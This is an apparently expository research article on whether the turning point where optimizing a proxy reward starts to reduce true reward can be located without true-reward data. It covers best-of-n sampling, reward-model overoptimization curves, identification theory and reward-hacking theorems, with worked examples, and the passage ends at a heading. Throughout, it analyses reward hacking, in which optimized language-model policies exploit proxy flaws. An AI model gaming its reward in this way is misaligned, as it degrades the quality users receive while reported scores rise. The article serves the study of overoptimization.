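# Can the Point Where Optimizing a Proxy Starts to Do Harm Be Found Without the True Objective?

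## What the turning point is and what it means to identify it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning, the measure is usually a *proxy*, a score that a computer can produce quickly and in bulk. A common proxy is the output of a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The *true objective*, or true reward, is what the designer actually wants, such as helpful and accurate answers. Checking it takes careful human work, so developers optimize the proxy instead. If the proxy is imperfect, the true reward often rises at first and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The *turning point*, or peak, is the amount of optimization at which the expected true reward is highest before it falls. A developer who knew the turning point could stop there, but finding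 it directly requires measuring the true reward, which is the work the proxy is meant to avoid.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is *best-of-n* sampling. A model produces n outputs, the proxy scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The outputs come from the *reference policy*, the model's output distribution before any optimization against the proxy. With n = 1, the output distribution is unchanged. A larger n selects more strongly for a high proxy score, so n serves as a measure of *optimization strength*.

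*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes a real example in which a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model picked the winner at each n. A much larger reward model then scored the winners, and its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true reward.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold reward |
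|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer at n = 10, but at larger n it picked the tornado answer instead. The gold reward on a single question varies irregularly, and here it even ends higher than it was for the sponge answer. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, and the turning point is a property of that average.

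Because n has no meaning outside best-of-n, researchers also measure optimization strength by *KL divergence*. This is the average, over outputs of the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become than it was under the reference policy. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank the reference outputs by proxy score and scale the ranks from 0 to 1, so that each output has a *proxy quantile* u. A single reference draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence from the uniform density is

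∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

an integral that appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-10 comes to 1.4 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9, and best-of-60,000 to about 10.

The formula assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the real divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long text answers, where the same answer rarely comes up twice, the two figures are close. Either way, a developer can calculate how far the optimized policy has moved without knowing the true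 reward, but still doesn't know how far it can move before optimization starts to do harm.

### The measured curve

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human labels would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues built a synthetic version of the problem, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as better. The researchers trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, keeping the rest for validation. They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights of the model producing the answers step by step towards a higher proxy score. Because the gold model could score any output, they could measure the gold reward at every strength of optimization.

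Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the average gold reward of the reference policy to zero. The curves that fitted were

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers arrived at both forms by trying candidates against data, without deriving them from a theory. The best-of-n form did pass a demanding test. They settled on it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment that ran to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails near the start.

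The peaks follow by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β),

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the original paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the paper's own formula that is the position of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which vanishes when

log d = α/β − 1,

and the height of the peak is β times that value of d.

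Small errors in the coefficients become large errors in the number of samples when d is converted back to n. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which is an n of about 147. If β is 0.20 instead, the peak moves only to d = 2.5, but n rises to about 1,400.

Gao and colleagues obtained α and β by fitting the curves to gold scores, so finding the turning point with these formulas requires the true reward or a stand-in for it, unless coefficients from an old run hold for a new one. The proxy scores can't be used instead. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for them, and their rough fits had a much smaller β, which would place the peak far too late.

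The peak's position on the horizontal axis also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so a peak measured in nats for one method does not apply to the other. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, a figure specific to those models and that method.

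*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning form fitted well, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the measurements did not show which formula to use for the peak.

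Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied the number M of comparisons behind the proxy from 600 to 300,000 and found that the gold reward at the peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. More preference data therefore raises the peak, but with quickly diminishing returns. They too found each peak by taking the n with the highest average gold score.

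The pattern also persists when the proxy is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against judges of this kind. At each step the policy wrote pairs of stories, the judge chose between them, and training made the chosen stories more likely. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold verdicts. The researchers converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. In one run, the policy and its judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict. The gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the rating from the policy's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared.

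The peak's position varied with the size of the policy. Against the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, whereas policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the recorded window. A stopping step chosen from one run would have been badly wrong for another. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with held-out votes on human-written stories 79 percent of the time, so the 803 and the 501 measure quality by that judge's standard and may differ from human readers' judgments.

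### Identification and estimation

Whether the peak can be found without gold scores is a question of *identification*, which statisticians and economists have studied for decades. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification, which concerns what can be learned from data at all. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, was concerned with the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations.

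In *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) illustrate the idea with a quantity whose average is μ₁ − μ₂, the difference between two unknown numbers. Suppose enough observations show that the average is −4. Then μ₁ and μ₂ could be 2 and 6, or 10 and 14, and more observations would not show which pair is correct. Assuming that μ₂ is three times μ₁ leaves 2 and 6 as the only solution. A weaker assumption, such as that μ₂ lies between 5 and 7, only narrows μ₁ to between 1 and 3.

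The same reasoning gives a test for whether the turning point can be identified. A *world* is a complete account of how outputs, proxy scores and true rewards are related. If two worlds satisfy the stated assumptions and produce exactly the same data but have different turning points, the data do not identify the turning point. One such pair is enough because any method would receive the same input in both worlds and return the same answer, which would be wrong in at least one of them. The turning point is *identifiable* if no such pair exists, since the data and assumptions then determine it uniquely. Otherwise, the *identified set* contains every turning point consistent with the data and assumptions.

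Suppose a developer's data and assumptions are consistent with two possible worlds. Under best-of-n, the true reward follows d(2 − d) in world A and d(0.8 − 0.2d) in world B. It peaks at d = 1 (n of about 6) in world A and at d = 2 (n of about 147) in world B. The identified set contains those two values, and scoring another million outputs with the proxy would not remove either.

Estimation error differs from non-identifiability because more data of the same kind reduces it. Suppose the developer can buy gold scores and the best-of-n form holds. The average gold reward divided by d is then α − βd, which is linear in d, so the averages at two different strengths determine both coefficients and therefore identify the peak. With a limited number of labels, the measured averages and the peak computed from them are noisy, but the noise shrinks as labels accumulate. In the two-world example, more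 proxy data does not reduce the developer's uncertainty. Reducing it requires a different kind of data or a stronger assumption.

A narrow error bar on a predicted peak can therefore mislead, because it reflects the scatter of the data within one assumed model and leaves out other possible situations that would have produced the same data.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A developer worried about over-optimization may want to know whether a peak exists, where it is, where it would be safe to stop, or whether the run has already passed the peak. An assumption strong enough to answer one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

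**Whether a peak exists.** Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, says the true reward may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, its scores are wrong but it still ranks every output correctly, so more best-of-n sampling never lowers the expected true reward. Even an experiment with gold scores may not show whether there is a peak. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, which used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the highest gold rating came at step 460, where the main record stops, so the rating may have fallen later or not at all.

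**Locating the peak** is the demanding task, because the answer has to be a number. In the two-world example, the developer knows for certain that a peak exists but still cannot tell whether it is at n = 6 or n = 147.

**Where it is safe to stop.** Stopping safely requires less than finding the turning point. With n = 1, the developer neither gains nor loses true reward relative to the reference policy. A better choice is the *worst-case stopping point*, the strength with the highest guaranteed true reward across all worlds that the assumptions allow. In the example, stopping at d = 1 yields 1.00 in world A but only 0.60 in world B, and stopping at d = 2 yields 0 in world A and 0.80 in world B. Stopping at d = 1.5, or n of about 25, yields 0.75 in both, and no other strength guarantees as much. That makes it a sensible place to stop, even though it is not the peak in either world.

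Aouad and colleagues proved, in a model where true rewards follow a normal distribution, that a given number of comparisons can support only a limited gain. This limit rises with the KL divergence until the divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, then stays flat. They recommend a KL budget of about that order. Optimizing beyond the budget no longer raises the limit, but the reward of a particular system may begin to fall at a different point.

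**Whether the peak has passed.** Wahi gives a sign of over-optimization: from one step to the next, the proxy score rises while an independent measure of the task falls. This sign appears only after some harm has occurred, and it can mislead about the curve as a whole, because a curve that dips may climb again. A developer using best-of-n can recover by returning to a smaller n, but one who is training the model has to return to a saved copy. The surviving launch script from Raychev and colleagues evaluates the policy every 10 steps but saves its weights only every 50, so a developer who used it and discovered at step 460 that the policy had been best at step 320 would have to settle for the copy from step 300 or step 350.

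## Why proxy data alone cannot locate the peak

Worlds A and B in the example above had the same proxy data by assumption. With best-of-n sampling, this assumption is unnecessary because for every n there is a possible world whose true reward peaks at that n, and all of these worlds produce identical proxy data.

### The argument

We write m(u) for the average true reward of the reference outputs at proxy quantile u. If a higher proxy score always goes with a better answer, m increases from u = 0 to u = 1. If the proxy overrates some kind of bad answer, m dips at the quantiles where those answers occur.

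The argument starts from the premise that the optimizer responds to an output only through its proxy score. Best-of-n meets this condition, since two outputs with the same score have the same chance of winning. The winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward is a weighted average of m:

R(n) = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ m(u) du.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also work with proxy quantiles, which loses little information as long as different outputs have different scores. They call the turning point the hacking threshold and define it using the true reward.

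A further premise is that proxy data determine the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹ but not m. The developer knows these weights before drawing any samples, and scoring outputs adds only the raw score at each quantile.

The last premise is that the developer assumes nothing about how the proxy and the true objective are linked. Any function m that stays within the reward scale then describes a possible world. Two worlds with different m can have different peaks, yet they produce the same proxy data, so by the test in the previous section the peak is not identifiable.

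The same conclusion holds for reinforcement learning, although the weights differ. The policy that best trades expected proxy score against KL divergence multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(λ × score), where λ sets the strength of optimization, and rescales the results to sum to 1. These weights also depend only on the score. A real training run may depart from this policy and favour one output over another with the same score. The expected true reward is then the sum, over individual outputs, of each output's probability times its true reward. The developer can compute the probabilities, but proxy data constrain the true rewards no more than they constrain m.

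The weights do rule out some curves. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, doubling n can change its expected value by at most 0.25. This is because the probability that the selected sample's proxy quantile falls below u goes from uⁿ to u²ⁿ, and a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds its square by more than 0.25. A single doubling therefore can't ruin a good system, but the peak can still be at any n.

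### An almost perfect proxy

Suppose the true reward of an output equals its proxy quantile u, except that it is 0 for the top fraction q of outputs. These might be answers that exploit a bug in the reward model. Only quantiles up to 1 − q contribute to the average, so

R(n) = ∫₀^(1−q) n·uⁿ⁻¹ · u du = n/(n+1) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹.

The first factor reflects the gain from picking better answers and approaches 1 as n grows. The second reflects the loss from picking bugged ones and shrinks towards 0. Going from n to n + 1 raises the true reward exactly when (n + 1)² is less than 1/q, so the peak is close to n = 1/√q.

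| n | Mean proxy quantile | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, q = 0 | True reward, q = 1/100,000 | True reward, q = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 2.47 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.938 |
| 316 | 0.997 | 4.76 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.726 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 8.21 | 1.000 | 0.905 | below 0.001 |

With q = 1/1,000, the peak is at n = 31, and by n = 1,000 the true reward has dropped below its starting value. With q = 1/100,000, the peak is at n = 316. With q = 0, more sampling always helps, so there is no peak. The developer sees only the second and third columns of the table, which are the same in all three cases.

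This family alone can place the peak at any n, using any q between 1/(n+1)² and 1/n². For example, if the proxy is wrong about the top half of outputs, the peak is at n = 1, and optimization does harm from the first extra sample.

The proxy in this example is very good by ordinary standards. With q = 1/1,000, its correlation with the true reward is 0.994, and it ranks the worse of two random outputs higher only about 0.2 percent of the time. Wahi notes that automated judges in general can make a class of mistakes that is too rare to matter in a calibration check but still dominates the outputs an optimizer selects. Here only one reference output in a thousand is bugged, but at n = 1,000 the optimizer selects a bugged output 63 percent of the time.

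The peak also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi computed best-of-n exactly for a model with five possible outputs and a fixed true reward, which averages 0.31 before optimization. With a proxy that overrated two rare, poor outputs, the true reward rose to 0.68 at n = 8, then fell towards 0.10. It fell from the start when the proxy instead overrated the most common output. A developer who sees only the proxy scores cannot tell which outputs are overrated.

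The curve may also turn more than once. Suppose the true reward equals u, except that it is 0 for outputs in the top thousandth but below the top millionth. The expected true reward then reaches 0.938 at n = 31, falls to about 0.01 at n = 10,000 and climbs back above 0.999 by n = 10 million. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the best-of-n curve turns at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward. The example above contradicts this, so the theorem needs an extra condition on m.

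### Other statistics that leave out the truth

Besides the average proxy score, developers can measure the KL divergence, the entropy of the output distribution (how varied the outputs are), the variance of the proxy scores, and the activations (intermediate values) inside the model and the reward model.

The developer's records are like a table with one row per output and columns for its text, score, probability and activations, plus a blank column for its true reward. Two worlds can differ only in the true rewards that belong in the blank column, and any calculation on the other columns gives the same result in both. This applies even to statistics that nobody has invented yet and to a neural network trained on the whole table.

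More columns let the developer divide the outputs more finely, but the average true reward of each smaller group is as unknown as m(u), the average for all outputs at quantile u. This is true whether the group is the long answers at that quantile or the answers there that activate a certain feature. Someone could read and judge the answers in a group, but that would be measuring the true reward.

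A flattening proxy score is an unreliable signal to stop. Wahi warns that the true reward may start to deteriorate before the proxy stops improving. In the table above, the mean proxy quantile flattens at the same rate in every world, including the one where stopping would be a mistake. A statistic may have tracked the peak in earlier runs where someone measured the true reward, and detectors built on activations rely on this kind of regularity. Anyone who uses such a statistic on a new run is assuming that the regularity still holds.

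### Impossibility results of the same form

The closest earlier result concerns agents whose reward signal may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat the observed reward as the true reward after it has passed through an unknown corruption function. If every true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes to undo the swap, the observed rewards stay the same. Any agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. The researchers proved that every agent's worst-case regret, its shortfall from what the best possible agent would have earned, is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

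In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. With no assumptions about corruption, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is faulty. The same reversal is possible for best-of-n. Replacing m(u) with 1 − m(u) turns R(n) into 1 − R(n), so in the example with q = 1/1,000, the best choice, n = 31, becomes the worst.

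In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study whether what people want can be inferred from what they do. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a possibly biased or irrational planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. Only the behaviour can be observed. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer does not help, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the behaviour.

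Their paper also shows that preferring simple explanations does not make the inference possible. A fully rational person who wants some outcome and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite behave identically, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Other simple descriptions, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, are plainly useless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions," which observation cannot supply.

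A result about ordinary classifiers is closer to a developer's daily work. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) is about estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. It assumes perfect knowledge of the labeled old data and the unlabeled new data, and shows that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is identifiable if and only if the assumptions determine how likely each label is for each new input. These unknown probabilities play the same role as m.

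They illustrate it with two classes whose inputs form two overlapping bell curves. In the new data, one of the curves has become larger. One class may have become more common while each class looks the same as before, or certain inputs may have become more common while the chance of each label for a given input has stayed the same. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data exactly but generally imply different error rates, so a method that is right under one will be wrong under the other.

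Garg and colleagues nevertheless built an estimator, which counts the new inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the old data. In their experiments it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Methods can often work despite an impossibility result of this kind, but only while some assumption holds, and the unlabelled data can't show when it stops holding.

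Economists meet the problem as missing data. In the US Current Population Survey, more than 40 percent of people don't answer the questions about income. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write the average of an outcome y as

E(y) = E(y | observed) × P(observed) + E(y | missing) × P(missing).

We can determine every term on the right-hand side from the data except E(y | missing). If y lies between 0 and 1, the average lies in an interval as wide as the missing share. Surveying more people at the same response rate does not narrow this interval. R(n) is the same kind of average. With proxy data alone, the missing share is 100 percent at every n, so the interval covers the whole reward scale.

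*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes partial identification, in which the researcher starts with the weakest assumptions, reports the identified set, and then studies how far each stronger assumption narrows it. For most of the twentieth century, economists instead treated identification as all or nothing and adopted whatever assumptions would produce a single number. Partial identification suits the search for the turning point because an assumption too weak to fix the peak may still exclude some values of n.

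### Whether a proxy can be hacked at all

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a well-known theorem that sounds similar but makes a different claim. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

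The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains every small variation on some policy. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all the same. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never disagree across a whole region about which of two points has the higher value, they must increase in the same direction, unless one is constant.

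With a finite set of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies do exist, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the original result by adding this condition.

Hackability depends on whether a harmful change exists somewhere among the policies, so it does not determine the turning point, which is where harm begins along one particular path. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path optimization takes. In the almost-perfect-proxy example, the proxy is hackable in both the q = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100,000 worlds, but the peak is at 31 in the first and 316 in the second.

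A hackable proxy may also have no peak. Suppose the true reward equals u except between the 40th and 50th percentiles, where it is 0. The proxy then ranks an output at the 45th percentile above a better one at the 30th, which makes it hackable. But as n grows, best-of-n quickly becomes less likely to select an output from this band, and the true reward rises at every n. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the policy produced by the proxy performs well or badly.

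The two results also require different knowledge. Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, and someone who knew both could also calculate the peak. A developer who knows only the proxy can conclude from the theorem that an imperfect proxy is almost certainly hackable, but the theorem does not help them choose n.

### Three objections

Real objectives are not arbitrary, and no designer believes that quality drops to zero at exactly the top thousandth of outputs. This is true, but excluding that world is an assumption about m, and the assumption has to be specific to be of any use. Consider requiring m to be smooth. The function m(u) = u − uᵏ has no jumps or corners for any whole number k above 1, and it gives

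R(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+k),

which peaks at n = √k. With k = 1,000 the peak is near 32, and with k = 100,000 it is near 316, almost the same as in the version with a sudden drop. To locate the peak, the developer would have to say how sharply m may bend, and proxy data offer no support for any particular limit.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not locate the peak either. The simplest world is the one in which the proxy is right everywhere, so a developer who followed this rule would never stop optimizing. Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them grow stronger. Everitt and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own theorem, which they found unsurprising. They took it as a reason to state precisely how observed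 and true rewards are related.

A Bayesian can always choose an n by assigning a prior probability to each world, updating it in proportion to how well that world predicts the data, and picking the n with the highest expected true reward. But worlds that differ only in m predict the proxy data equally well, so the data don't change the odds between them. Proxy data can shift the Bayesian's beliefs about m only if the prior already links m to visible features of the proxy, for example by treating proxies with a few extreme scores as less trustworthy.

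A Bayesian who assigns a prior of one third to each of the three worlds in the table would choose n = 55. One who assigns 98 percent to the perfect proxy and 1 percent to each of the others would choose about n = 380. More proxy scores would not bring their choices closer together. Either choice may be a reasonable decision, as may a stopping point that guards against the worst case, but none of these locates the peak. Dominitz and Manski object to priors in missing-data problems because researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one.

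Everitt and colleagues show that a prior can fail badly. They consider environments where at most a few states have corrupted rewards and most states are good, and a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize true reward rather than observed reward. After seeing every observed reward, the agent chooses one state and stays there forever. In some environment with the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward. With 100 states open to corruption, the agent's regret per step in that environment approaches 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

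The strongest objection is that a reward model is trained on human judgments, which are measurements of the true objective. This breaks the third premise, because the labels restrict m for the behaviour they cover. However, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that reward functions learned from human data often fail outside the range of behaviour seen in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a typical training run in which a high proxy score goes with real quality early on, but no longer does once the policy produces outputs unlike those in the training data.

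Best-of-n draws its candidates from the reference policy, but a labelled sample of that policy's outputs includes few of the answers with the highest proxy scores. A set of 200,000 labelled answers would probably contain none from the top millionth, yet an error confined to that millionth puts the peak near n = 1,000.

Methods for judging a new policy from records of an old one have the same gap. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) handles cases the old policy never tried by assuming only that outcomes lie between a known minimum and maximum, which gives a range for the new policy's average outcome. For best-of-n, this range widens as n grows. Suppose labels show that the true reward equals u for all outputs below the top thousandth, and no output in the top thousandth has been labelled. At n = 31, the winner comes from the unlabelled part 3 percent of the time, and the expected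 true reward lies between 0.938 and 0.969. At n = 1,000, it comes from that part 63 percent of the time, and the expected true reward lies between 0.367 and 0.999.

These labels do rule out a peak before n = 31. Up to that point, each extra draw makes every quantile in the unlabelled part more likely to be selected, so that part cannot lower the true reward. The labelled part's contribution also grows with each draw. Beyond 31, the labels don't help locate the peak. Depending on the true reward of the top thousandth of outputs, the peak may be at 31, at any larger n, or may not exist.

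## Assuming a shape for the curve

Given the labels in the last example, the peak could be at n = 31 or anywhere above it. A developer might try to narrow this range by assuming that the curve has a single peak, meaning that the true reward rises up to some strength of optimization and then falls. Most published plots of over-optimization look like this, and the assumption sounds mild.

Assuming that the curve has a single peak doesn't help locate the peak from proxy data alone. In the almost-perfect-proxy example, the curve has a single peak in every world with q above 0. That peak can be at any n, depending on the world, but the proxy data are the same in all of these worlds.

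### Searching with true measurements

The assumption becomes useful once the developer can measure the true reward at chosen strengths. They can then compare the average true reward at n and at n + 1. If the extra draw helps, the peak is above n, and if it doesn't, the peak is at n or below. Each comparison at the middle of the remaining range halves the candidates, so ten exact comparisons find the peak among 1,024 values of n. Without the assumption, the developer would have to measure all 1,024, because a comparison at one strength would give no information about distant ones.

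Real measurements are noisy, so values of n close to the peak are very hard to compare. With q = 1/1,000, the true rewards at n = 31 and n = 32 differ by about 0.00002, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of labels. But mistakes near the peak matter little, because any n from 20 to 50 gives a true reward within 0.007 of the best.

### Does best-of-n guarantee a single peak?

If best-of-n always produced a single peak, the developer wouldn't have to assume anything about the true reward. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues from the previous section comes close to this because it shows that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward. The curve can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise ("reward grokking").

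A simpler counterexample than the earlier one makes it easier to see where the proof goes wrong. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for outputs with a proxy quantile from 0.5 up to 0.98, and again from 0.9999 upwards, and is 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward is the probability that the winner lands in one of the two good bands:

R(n) = 0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| n | True reward |
|---|---|
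| 1 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.873 |
| 50 | 0.369 |
| 250 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 |
| 50,000 | 0.993 |

The curve peaks at n = 5, loses almost all of that height by n = 250, and rises above its first peak at about n = 21,000. This true reward is bounded and non-negative, so the theorem should cover it, but the curve has both a peak and a valley. Slightly smoothing the jumps in the true reward would barely change these values, so smoothness is not the missing condition.

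The proof starts from the slope of the curve, treating n as a continuous quantity:

R′(n) = ∫₀¹ m(u) · (1/n + log u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

For a given n, the bracket is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so the product m(u) · (1/n + log u) changes sign at most once. Khalaf and colleagues then apply Samuel Karlin's result that if a fixed function of u changes sign once, its average under the best-of-n weights changes sign at most once as n grows. But their function changes with n, because n appears inside the bracket. Its sign changes at u = 0.82 when n = 5, at 0.996 when n = 250 and at 0.99995 when n = 20,000. Karlin's result therefore puts no limit on how often the slope changes sign.

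Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that avoids this problem. They look at what one more draw adds:

R(n+1) − R(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dm(u).

The new draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n draws all fall below u and the new one lands above it, and dm(u) is the change in average true reward at u. Only the weight depends on n, so Karlin's result applies, and the best-of-n curve has no more turns than m.

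In the example, m steps up at 0.5, down at 0.98 and up again at 0.9999, which gives

R(n+1) − R(n) = 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.0001 × 0.9999ⁿ.

Each term decays more slowly than the one before it. The first keeps the sum positive up to n = 4, the second then makes it negative until n is about 260, and the third makes it positive for all larger n.

The theorem therefore holds for a peak if we also assume that m(u) has a single peak. Suppose m rises up to some quantile u* and falls after it. Dividing the sum above by u*ⁿ gives each rise or fall a factor of (u/u*)ⁿ, which shrinks with n for the rises below u* and grows with n for the falls above it. So once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw helps either, and a developer who stops at the first such n has found the global peak. If m never falls, the curve never falls either, and if m falls from the start, the best choice is n = 1.

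Relying on this condition means assuming that average true quality never recovers once it starts to fall as proxy rank rises, and the proxy scores contain no evidence about that. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because best-of-n can smooth out a change of direction in m. In the earlier example, where outputs between the 40th and 50th percentiles are worthless, m falls and recovers while the curve rises at every n.

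Gui and colleagues also point out that m may have a single peak on every question but several peaks on average. The example above can arise this way. Suppose that on half of the questions the good answers are between the 50th and 98th percentiles, and on the other half only the top ten-thousandth are good. The true reward then rises and falls on the first half of the questions and rises throughout on the second. The average over all questions is half of the R(n) in the table, with the same peak, valley and recovery. Since the turning point is a property of the average, a developer would need the condition to hold for the average m, and a plausible mixture of easy and hard questions can break it.

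In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Khalaf and colleagues still repeat the original claim that the expected true reward has at most one extremum. They present it as the idea behind HedgeTune, their algorithm for choosing the strength from paired proxy and true scores. Gui and colleagues build on the earlier paper's framework and do not mention an error in it.

The error matters in practice because a search that assumes a single peak can end in the valley. Suppose a developer in the table's example searches between n = 1 and n = 1,000 by halving the range. At n = 500 an extra draw helps slightly, so the search discards everything below and ends at n = 1,000, where the true reward is 0.095. A developer who instead started at n = 1 and stopped at the first draw that didn't help would have stopped at n = 5, with a true reward of 0.873. The second method needs the same assumption to guarantee the global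 peak, but it fails less badly because it has measured an improvement at every step.

### The shapes that measured curves take

Gui and colleagues also measured how often a single interior peak occurs, using tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. From a public collection with 32 answers per question, they computed best-of-n curves for 13 reward models on five tasks. Only one of the 65 curves, for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on a set of programming problems, rose and then fell by a clearly measurable amount. It peaked at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three other reward models clearly reduced correctness on the same problems from the first extra draw, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

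A developer who assumed that every curve has an interior peak would therefore have been wrong about these three, and would have found no peak in most of the others, at least up to n = 32. The shape of the curves at larger n is unknown. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some limit, a different true reward function exists that gives almost the same curve up to that limit but later falls back to its average for a random output. Changing the true reward on a small enough share of the highest-scoring outputs is sufficient. Even measurements of the true reward therefore can't show that a rising curve will keep rising.

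### Assuming a formula

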